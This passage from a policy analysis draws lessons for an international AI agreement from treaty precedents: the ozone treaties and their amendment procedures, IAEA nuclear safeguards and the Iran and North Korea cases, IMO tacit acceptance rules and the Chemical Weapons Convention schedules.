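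Negotiators could let a state leave a treaty while keeping some of its duties in force. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, continues to protect existing investments for twenty years after a state withdraws. An AI agreement could let a state leave after four months but keep inspectors in its existing data centres for another year. The other members would then learn whether it was preparing a large training run. A state determined to race might expel the inspectors, but doing so would warn the others.

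### Penalties and a known danger point

The experiments and the treaty statistics agree most closely that transparency is not enough. Students who could see each other's contributions still gave too little, and treaties with transparency or oversight rules did no better than those without them. Treaties with enforcement did do better, but this could be because governments that already expect to comply have less reason to avoid treaties with penalties. The students, however, did not choose their conditions, and they cooperated when they stood to lose by holding back, which makes it more likely that penalties themselves help.

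The evidence that a clear danger line helps comes only from the laboratory, because none of the four features in the pooled study measures whether governments knew where the danger began. But a clear line and a penalty can partly substitute for each other. Suppose that in the 2012 game with an uncertain danger point, everyone else gives all twenty chips. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses an expected 20 cents, for an expected gain of 80 cents. A fine of more than 80 cents per missing chip would remove the temptation, even if the danger point remained uncertain.

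The fine works only if someone notices the missing chip. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed €1.60 to work. Inspection and penalties therefore depend on each other, and the weak record of oversight bodies in the pooled study is no reason to leave inspectors out of an AI agreement.

Barrett and Dannenberg favour trade restrictions as a penalty, but their later work is more cautious. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) describes another experiment, which linked cooperation on trade to cooperation on a shared problem. The link helped or hurt depending on how much players stood to gain from trade compared with solving the problem. Governments that gained a great deal from American or Chinese AI might keep trading with a violator. They would be more likely to carry out a penalty that did them little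 harm, such as withholding new AI chips from a country that had exceeded the limit, provided the country could not make enough of its own.

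## The ozone treaties: limits tightened without a new treaty

The treaties that protect the ozone layer combine firm limits with the kind of trade penalty that Barrett and Dannenberg favour. The parties to the treaties have tightened the limits repeatedly. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays from the 1930s, drift up to the ozone layer, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone.

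### From research to a ban in eleven years

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and to sharing data but required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), the lowest reading of the year fell from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 124 in 1985. Before 1979 nobody had observed a value below 220.

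The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set the first limits. They apply to both production and consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The parties have since replaced the original CFC schedule twice.

| Agreed in | CFC limit for developed countries, as a share of 1986 consumption |
|---|---|
| 1985 | None |
| 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
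| 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

A developed country that consumed 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could have consumed 80,000 tonnes in 1996 under the original schedule. Under the 1992 schedule it could consume none, except for uses the parties had exempted.

By 1988 scientists had firmly linked the ozone hole to CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, had announced that it would stop making them. Because better evidence and the prospect of substitutes came at about the same time, it is hard to tell how far governments would have gone with only one of them.

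In 2016 the parties extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. This change, the Kigali Amendment, commits countries to cut HFC consumption by 80% by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat, the treaties' administrative office at the United Nations, reports in *Kigali Amendment* (2026) that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets.

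### Two speeds of change

The parties can tighten an existing limit by adjustment. Article 6 requires them to assess the limits at least every four years, using panels of experts on science, technology and economics. Under Article 2(9), a party may then propose an adjustment at least six months before a meeting. The parties must first try to reach consensus, but may vote if they fail. The result binds every party six months after the United Nations sends out the decision.

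The original voting rule, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, required approval by two-thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of total consumption. A few large consumers could therefore block a change. The current version, also published by the Ozone Secretariat, drops the consumption test and requires the two-thirds to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose a limit on the other.

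In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus. The ozone treaties therefore show that governments will accept a rule under which they could be outvoted, but they do not show that a major power would obey after losing a vote. Leaving would also have been slow. Finke notes that a state can withdraw only after four years, with a year's notice, and that none has done so.

Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which is slower because states must ratify it. A meeting in London in June 1990 adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect the following March, but the amendment did not take effect until August 1992, and then only for states that had ratified it. The World Meteorological Organization reported that the Kigali Amendment had 164 parties by September 2025, almost nine years after its adoption. More than thirty parties to the protocol had still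 not joined it.

The 1987 text also allowed limits to tighten without a further decision. The cut to 50% would apply automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided to stop it. A framework convention that left the cut to a later protocol would have required governments that wanted it to win a second negotiation.

### How methyl bromide reached a phase-out

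The parties applied both procedures to methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. By 1992 scientists had established that the bromine it releases destroys ozone, and estimated that a tonne of methyl bromide did 0.7 times as much damage as a tonne of CFC-11. The protocol did not cover the gas, so in November 1992 the parties adopted an amendment that froze developed countries' use at 1991 levels from 1995.

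After the 1994 scientific assessment, the parties could use the faster adjustment procedure. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* in 1995 lowered methyl bromide's ozone-depletion potential from 0.7 to 0.6, and the parties agreed at the same meeting to phase the gas out in developed countries by 2010. In September 1997 they brought the date forward to 2005, with cuts of 25% in 1999, 50% in 2001 and 70% in 2003. The new schedule became law six months after the United Nations notified governments, but it bound only the states that had ratified the 1992 amendment, because an adjustment can't tighten a rule that a state never accepted.

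The lower damage estimate left the limit unchanged in practice. A country that used 1,000 tonnes in 1991 had a baseline of 700 weighted tonnes under the old figure and 600 under the new one, but a limit of half the baseline allowed 500 tonnes of gas in both cases. An AI treaty with a fixed cap would lack this protection. If it counted chips in H100-equivalents and inspectors halved their estimate of a certain chip's performance, a state would be allowed to own twice as many of those chips.

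Some farmers had no good replacement by 2005. The treaty text in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets the parties permit production for uses they agree are critical. In the first year of the phase-out, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, although these shrank in later years. Exemptions let the parties set an ambitious date before everyone had a substitute, but a large country clearly benefited a lot from them. The MIRI draft's exemptions for individual training runs could attract similar pressure.

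### What brought states in and kept them there

Article 4 discourages states from staying outside the treaty by restricting trade with them. Parties may not buy controlled substances from non-parties or, under later versions, sell to them. A state that has refused the rules for one substance counts as a non-party for that substance, so a government that declines an amendment also loses trade. This partly addresses the problem of states that join a framework convention and then refuse its protocols. The equivalent ban for HFCs does not begin until 2033, which may be one reason some states have been slow to ratify the Kigali Amendment.

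Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could delay their cuts by ten years, so their CFC phase-out came in 2010. In the late 1980s they argued that the delay was not enough, since richer countries had caused most of the damage and owned most of the replacement technology.

The parties responded in 1990 by creating the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of complying. For example, it can pay for a refrigerator factory to replace its equipment so that it can stop using CFCs. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most projects. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for better terms. The fund and the protocol's trade restrictions both gave them reasons to join.

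Paying for compliance is a continuing commitment. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, KT Press reports. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year package was a record $965 million. A fund for AI could help smaller countries pay for inspections and supervised computing, but no plausible sum would compensate the United States or China for giving up a race that it expected to win.

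The protocol treats members that miss their targets more leniently than outsiders. An Implementation Committee of ten parties examines each case and recommends help, a warning or, as a last resort, the suspension of treaty rights. In 1995, Russia said that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The parties agreed a plan with it, restricted its exports and encouraged donors to pay for closing its factories. Russian CFC production ended in 2000, almost five years late. That delay was tolerable for CFCs, but a state that kept training AI above the cap for five years could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement.

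### What has happened to the ozone layer

The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* says that the amount of these substances above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment it cites projected that, if policies stayed the same, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

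The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the treaty works. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NASA attributes the change to an unusually strong polar vortex, a band of wind that isolates cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, an ozone researcher, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000 (quoted in The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). Such yearly variation is the noise that Koremenos thought could make renegotiation pointless. The ozone parties overcome it by measuring the chemicals directly and comparing the outcome with a model of what would otherwise have happened.

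These results make the protocol a clear exception to the pooled finding that environmental treaties, on average, have no measurable effect. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because several countries had already restricted CFCs in aerosols and companies were developing substitutes. But the protocol applied the phase-out to companies and countries that had little reason to stop on their own.

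### The CFC-11 emissions that nobody reported

By 2010 the phase-out covered developing countries too, and reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero. But the decline in the amount in the air slowed after 2012, when it should have held steady or sped up. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, above the average for 2002–2012. Leaks from old refrigerators and foam could not easily explain the rise, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

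The Environmental Investigation Agency then found Chinese companies using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. In 2019 scientists traced 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, using wind models and readings from stations in South Korea and Japan. The Chinese government inspected factories and destroyed illegal stocks, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise.

The monitoring worked because it did not depend on governments' reports, but it took roughly six years to detect the rise. Emissions then fell within about a year. The stations could not locate the source of the rest of the increase because many regions have no station nearby.

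That gap remains. The November 2026 meeting discussed new monitoring stations, mainly in the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them. Another unexplained discrepancy is that scientists infer larger emissions of HFC-23 from the air than countries report. HFC-23 is a by-product of making another refrigerant. *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol* (Du Toit, 2023) gives its lifetime as 228 years. The parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. Evidently, finding a violation doesn't guarantee a quick response, even in a regime with this much experience.

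### How much of this would work for AI

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and even fewer make advanced AI chips. In both cases, governments can control a physical product near its source. But every new refrigerator needed more refrigerant, so closing a factory reduced the harm CFCs could do. People can copy a trained AI model at almost no cost, so controls on chips would do little about a dangerous model already released.

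Ozone inspectors also had an unusual advantage, because CFCs made secretly in one country eventually reach instruments in another. A hidden training run uses a lot of electricity but leaves no such chemical trace, and taking six years to find one would probably be far too long.

The biggest difference between CFCs and advanced AI is that CFCs had substitutes. Companies could stop making them and still sell refrigerators that worked just as well, and producers of the new chemicals stood to gain from a ban on the old ones. A government that halts frontier training gives up abilities that nothing else yet provides. Safer kinds of AI might become a substitute, and their developers might then lobby for stricter limits on the rest, but negotiators could not count on this.

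An AI agreement would also need a much faster timetable than the ozone treaties have. NOAA's schedule for the 2026 scientific assessment starts with a discussion paper in 2024 and ends with delivery of the full report in December 2026, and studies had to be accepted for publication by June 2026 to be included. If a study accepted that month justified a tighter limit, a party could propose one for the meeting in late 2027, and it could bind all parties by mid-2028, two years after the study was accepted. If the length of tasks that AI can manage doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in that time.

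Most of this delay comes from the timetable rather than from adjustment itself. Article 6 sets only a maximum interval between assessments, and the early ozone assessments came out in 1989, 1991 and 1994. The parties to an AI treaty could commission assessments every few months, meet at short notice and let changes take effect within weeks. But a faster process would leave less time to examine the evidence, and governments might be less willing to let a quick vote bind them.

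The voting rules would also be difficult to copy. Suppose one state had 55% of the world's AI computing power (an invented figure) and votes followed the 1987 rule, with computing power in place of consumption. Tightening a limit would need the support of states with half the computing power, and cancelling a scheduled cut would need states with two-thirds. The other states would have only 45%, so the largest could block either decision. The current rule, which requires a majority in each of two groups, works no better if one group consists only of the United States and China. Both would have to agree, so each would have a veto, as in the MIRI draft.

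The ozone parties have had little reason to work out how to end a limit. Once substitutes were available, hardly anyone wanted CFCs back, and exemptions could cover the remaining needs. But some governments would probably want an AI cap lifted while others still thought it necessary. The nearest precedent is the 1987 rule for the cut to 50%, which required support from parties with a larger share of consumption to cancel a cut than to add one. AI negotiators could similarly make a cap harder to raise than to lower.

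## Nuclear inspection: rules rebuilt after failures

The ozone treaties changed mainly by tightening their limits. The central promise of nuclear non-proliferation, that most states will not build nuclear weapons, has stayed the same since 1968, but governments have rebuilt the inspections that check it. The biggest change came after inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in a country they visited regularly.

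### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority with far greater powers than any nuclear inspectorate has had since. The authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mining. States that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would give them up once the controls were working.

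The Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear weapons first and set up controls afterwards. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while the United States kept its weapons for an unspecified time. The talks stalled, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe blame early Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

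MIRI's draft AI agreement would also grant very strong powers at the start, but it avoids part of Baruch's problem by giving China an equal vote. China could still see the agreement as unequal, because American companies would keep their existing models and, with them, much of any lead they had when it took effect.

Zaidi and Dafoe's history gives some support to MIRI's view that political will can appear suddenly. They find that between 1944 and 1951, leaders seriously considered plans that would normally have seemed naive. But the leaders reached no agreement, so a crisis may not help much unless somebody already has a plan that the rival power can accept.

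### From single reactors to whole countries

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in 1957 with a much smaller task. Its main aim was to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", according to its *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016). The agency would help countries with civilian nuclear projects and check that they did not use the help for weapons. It could inspect other activities only if the state agreed.

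The agency calls its checks safeguards. The first general system, which it published in 1965 as INFCIRC/66, covered specific items, such as a reactor that one country had sold to another. Inspectors could examine the reactor's records, count its fuel and follow any plutonium it produced. But the buyer could build a second reactor on its own without having to tell the inspectors about it.

India, Israel and Pakistan still have safeguards of this kind. According to Energy Jobline (2025), the IAEA concluded that the items under safeguards in these countries remained in peaceful use in 2024. All three have nuclear weapons, which they built outside the safeguards.

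The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) closed much of this gap when it entered into force in 1970. It recognised five nuclear powers and required every other party to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, those states were promised access to civilian nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. The IAEA's model for the new full-scope agreements, INFCIRC/153, followed in 1971.

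Full-scope safeguards work like an audit. For each plant, inspectors calculate:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships out 100 kg. It should have 320 kg left. If inspectors measure only 311 kg, 9 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb, so the inspectors would have to establish whether the gap was due to theft or measurement error. Seals and cameras help them detect movement of material between visits.

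The calculation can reveal only the loss of material that the state has declared. Routine inspections were also limited to agreed points at declared sites. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere if it thought a state's information was inadequate, but before 1991 it had not used this power to look for secret facilities.

### What Iraq had hidden

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. The agency could still account for the highly enriched fuel that Iraq had declared, so its audit had not revealed the programme.

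The IAEA made some changes quickly. States used to send it the design of a new plant about six months before nuclear material arrived, but in 1992 its 35-member Board of Governors asked for designs as soon as a government decided to build. Some other measures needed new legal authority, according to an IAEA paper. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an analysis by the US State Department, describes four years of work by IAEA staff before a committee agreed on a text. The Board approved this text, the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), in May 1997, six years after inspectors exposed Iraq's programme.

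A state that accepts the protocol must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste (Congressional Research Service, 2017). It must also report related research and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* notes that this includes research that uses no nuclear material, which an audit of material would never detect. Inspectors can take environmental samples at any location the agency specifies. They might wipe a surface with a cloth and test the cloth for traces of enriched uranium. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives the minimum notice as 24 hours for undeclared sites and two hours for certain inspections at declared ones.

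| Safeguards | What the state must report | Where inspectors can go | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-by-item (INFCIRC/66) | The specific reactors, material or equipment covered | Sites that hold those items | Everything else in the country |
| Full-scope (INFCIRC/153) | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Agreed points at declared sites, and elsewhere by special inspection | Undeclared material and plants |
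| Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) | The whole nuclear industry, related research and equipment | Other locations as well, at short notice | Activities that leave no trace, or sites the state refuses to open |

These changes did not require amending the NPT, because the treaty requires states to accept safeguards but leaves the details to their agreements with the IAEA. An amendment would have needed the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's Board.

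The protocol still binds only the states that choose it. As of 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states with protocols in force, 138 of which also had full-scope agreements. At the end of 2024, 47 states had full-scope safeguards but no protocol, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for all states. Under the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional*, a state with a full-scope agreement that adopts the protocol must accept every measure in the text, so governments cannot choose only the easy parts.

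Even with the protocol, the agency cannot always establish whether a state has undeclared nuclear activities. Energy Jobline reports that for 2024 the agency was still checking for such activities in 61 states and could confirm only that their declared material remained in peaceful use.

An AI agreement that allowed inspectors only into declared data centres would repeat the weakness of the 1971 system. A government could keep accurate records for those centres and train a prohibited model somewhere else. Giving inspectors access to undeclared sites in the first agreement would be safer, since the nuclear agency took six years to write such a rule and dozens of states have still not accepted it. Governments would worry about military and commercial secrets, but the Additional Protocol offers a compromise by letting a state cover sensitive equipment or restrict part of a visit as long as it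 gives inspectors another way to answer their question.

### The bargain of 1995

When the NPT's 25-year term ended in 1995, a majority of the parties could extend the treaty either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, and the decision would bind all of them without new ratification. This gave the states without nuclear weapons some bargaining power, because the nuclear powers wanted a permanent treaty.

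To make the NPT permanent, the nuclear powers agreed to stronger reviews every five years and a list of disarmament goals, including a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. They also backed a resolution Arab states wanted, which called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The parties then extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

The extension kept the treaty from expiring, but it also removed the deadline that had helped the other states win these promises. Governments adopted the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The Middle East still has no such zone. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement at the review conference over a proposal to hold talks on creating one, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

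An AI agreement might involve a similar exchange, in which states without frontier developers accept permanent limits in return for a share of AI's benefits. Those states would have more leverage if the limits had to be renewed every few years and the benefits had to arrive before each renewal. But a major power could then let the limits lapse, which is also the weakness of Finke's five-year term.

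### The 2026 review conference

The NPT review conference that ended on 22 May 2026 failed to agree on a final document, which needed unanimous support. After four weeks of talks, the conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the eight-page draft forward. This was the third failure in a row, and parties last adopted a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

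The Arms Control Association reports that the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) calls this the third consecutive deadlock over a single regional issue and argues that the conferences should not focus on such issues. Viet called the wording on Iran a very important reason for the failure, but said other sections had also caused difficulties.

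Negotiators weakened the text but still failed to agree. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that they had removed a reference to Iran's breach of its duties, all concern about North Korea's weapons, and a call for new arms talks between the United States and Russia.

The NPT and the safeguards agreements remain in force despite the failure. The IAEA's Board can decide most matters by majority vote, so it can act when a review conference cannot. For AI, this is a reason to leave inspection methods to a body that decides by majority vote rather than put them in a document that any government can block.

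### North Korea's withdrawal

The NPT has the usual clause allowing a state to withdraw over extraordinary events, with three months' notice. The state must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but the treaty gives nobody the power to reject the explanation.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and accepted full-scope safeguards in 1992. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency soon found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. When the agency asked for a special inspection of two further sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal one day before the notice period ended. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that only that one day of notice remained. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

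Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The NPT parties have never formally settled the question. A better clause could have prevented at least the argument about dates, for example by stating that a suspended notice period must start again from the beginning.

Unlike in Iraq, inspectors in North Korea found evidence of a problem early. Governments then failed to agree on a response that would keep the country in the treaty and stop its programme. A notice period for an AI agreement would have the same weakness unless members decided beforehand what they would do during it. With Finke's four months, they might spend most of it discussing whether the withdrawal was lawful.

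### The Iran agreement and its expiry dates

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For fifteen years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. Several limits on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, would last about ten years.

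Opponents in Israel and the US Congress objected that Iran could obey the limits until they expired, recover economically and then lawfully build a much larger enrichment programme, which could make material for a bomb in very little time. Supporters replied that some duties would continue after the limits ended. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points to the Additional Protocol, which would have given inspectors wider access permanently once Iran ratified it. But the agreement did not require Iran to seek ratification until 2023. In the meantime, Iran applied the protocol provisionally and could stop doing so.

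President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018, giving its expiry dates as one reason. Iran announced a partial withdrawal a year later. In February 2021 it told the IAEA that it would stop applying the protocol, according to a timeline published by KVIA. Opponents had feared that the main enrichment limit would end in about 2031, but Iran was already exceeding it in 2019. For an AI agreement, it would be wise to bring lasting duties, such as inspections, into force before temporary ones.

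The agreement also included an unusual penalty called snapback. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* explains that a party could report a serious violation and start a 30-day countdown. The earlier UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

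Britain, France and Germany started the countdown in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The resolution behind the penalty was due to expire on 18 October. Tehran Times' *End of the 'unipolar order'* reports that China's UN ambassador maintains it did expire that day and that the old sanctions are no longer in force. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed extending the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). An automatic penalty can evidently avoid a veto, but major powers can still refuse to apply it. If the United States or China rejected a similar penalty in an AI agreement, the other members would have the same problem.

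Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Before the first attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235. The agency uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its measure for one bomb, so this stock could supply about ten after further enrichment. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency does not know what has happened to the stock, and that its Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026.

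Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling, Murphy (2026) writes in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. A senior member of Iran's parliament has said the parliament could quickly pass a law to leave the NPT if the leadership decided to, according to Kommersant's *Iran's Parliament Is Ready to Leave the NPT "in the Shortest Possible Time"*.

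The MIRI draft permits military strikes on a prohibited AI project as a last resort. Iran's case suggests that even successful strikes could leave the attackers knowing less about what remained. That would be particularly dangerous with AI, because a government could copy a trained model to another site before the attack.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Many of the works Hatz reviewed express doubt that an AI agency could copy the IAEA, because software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, private companies lead AI development, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has persuaded governments that the danger is real. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful as a source of ideas about strategy, warnings about past mistakes and examples of ambitious plans. This defence is reasonable, but Hatz selected works that examined nuclear history for lessons and left out those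 that discussed the comparison without enough study of a nuclear case. These criteria probably favoured works that found the comparison useful.

Proposals to track chips rely on a closer analogy, since chips and enriched uranium are both physical products that few countries can make. But inspectors can measure whether a state's uranium is enriched to a level closer to reactor fuel or a weapon, while the same chip can run both a permitted medical model and a banned training run. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, add that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that nuclear technology has no close equivalent to the release of a trained model. Baker is more optimistic, and thinks AI inspection could become about as manageable as nuclear inspection if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.

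The difference in speed is harder to overcome. The IAEA was forty years old when it adopted the Additional Protocol. Even if an AI inspectorate corrected its rules within six years of discovering a failure, as the IAEA did after Iraq's exposure, the technology those rules covered might no longer be in use. The Board's 1992 decision on plant designs is a better model, because it relied on powers the agency already had.

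The NPT also restricts the leading powers much less than an AI cap would. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons and shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting them. Both kept their arsenals, and only separate treaties between them set numerical limits. The United States and China might similarly agree to keep dangerous AI away from other states long before either accepted a limit on its own training runs.

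## Other treaties: quick technical changes, deadlock and withdrawal

The International Atomic Energy Agency took six years to write new inspection rules after inspectors exposed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Shipping regulators had a worse record in the 1960s, when governments agreed on one safety rule after another and none took effect. They solved the problem by counting a government's failure to reply as acceptance.

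### Silence as consent at the International Maritime Organization

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, looks after the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version in six years between 1966 and 1973. IMO's *Conventions* explains that an amendment then usually needed formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and that none of these amendments received enough acceptances. An older convention on oil pollution had the same problem, and i-law's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* lists a 1971 amendment to it as still not in force.

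In 1974 governments wrote a new SOLAS convention that included all the stalled amendments and replaced formal acceptance with tacit acceptance for most of the technical rules. Under Article VIII, reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, a government must submit a change at least six months before IMO's Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Two-thirds of the governments voting in the committee must approve it. The parties then have two years to object, or as little as one year if the committee agrees. The change fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends.

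Suppose a convention has 150 parties, and 60 accept an amendment, 20 object and 70 never reply. The amendment fails under the old rule, which required 100 acceptances, but passes under tacit acceptance because blocking it would take 51 objections, or fewer if they came from states with very large fleets.

According to IMO, amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months, though some take longer. The UK government's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2020) lists four amendments. One took 19 months from adoption to entry into force in Britain, two took 30 months and one took 43. Part of the delay is deliberate, because IMO groups many SOLAS changes to take effect together every four years, which gives shipbuilders time to prepare.

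Even the minimum of about 18 months after adoption would be slow for AI. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would double more than four times in that period. But if negotiators shortened the periods to a few weeks, silence would be weaker evidence of consent.

Tacit acceptance does not cover the articles of SOLAS or the first chapter of its annex. Changes to those still need formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties and bind only the states that accept them. Amendments to IMO's founding convention also need formal acceptance by two-thirds of its members. The members agreed to enlarge IMO's council in November 1993, and the change entered into force nine years later, in November 2002, according to i-law. i-law lists a further set of amendments from 2021 as not yet in force. Largely the same governments handle both kinds of change, so tacit acceptance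 probably saves years, although council seats are also more contentious than rules about lifeboats, which may explain some of the delay.

A government that objects to a successful SOLAS amendment does not have to apply it, but other countries need not recognise its ships' safety certificates on the matters the amendment covers. An AI agreement could copy this by letting a state reject a new testing method and letting other members then refuse its test results when its companies try to sell models abroad. That would put pressure on countries that depend on exports, but it would not affect models that a government kept for its own use.

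### Adding Novichok agents to the chemical weapons lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Its Article XV makes the main text very hard to change. A majority of all the parties must vote for an amendment, no party may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it.

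Technical changes to the annexes have a simpler procedure. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it supports the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change binds all parties 180 days after they are notified of its approval. If any party objects, the full Conference of the parties decides at its next session. Negotiators excluded from this procedure the rules on challenge inspections, in which one state demands an inspection of another. States that accepted those inspections could therefore be confident that the inspections would not quickly become more intrusive.

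The lists did not change for 23 years. In March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. None of the lists included it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

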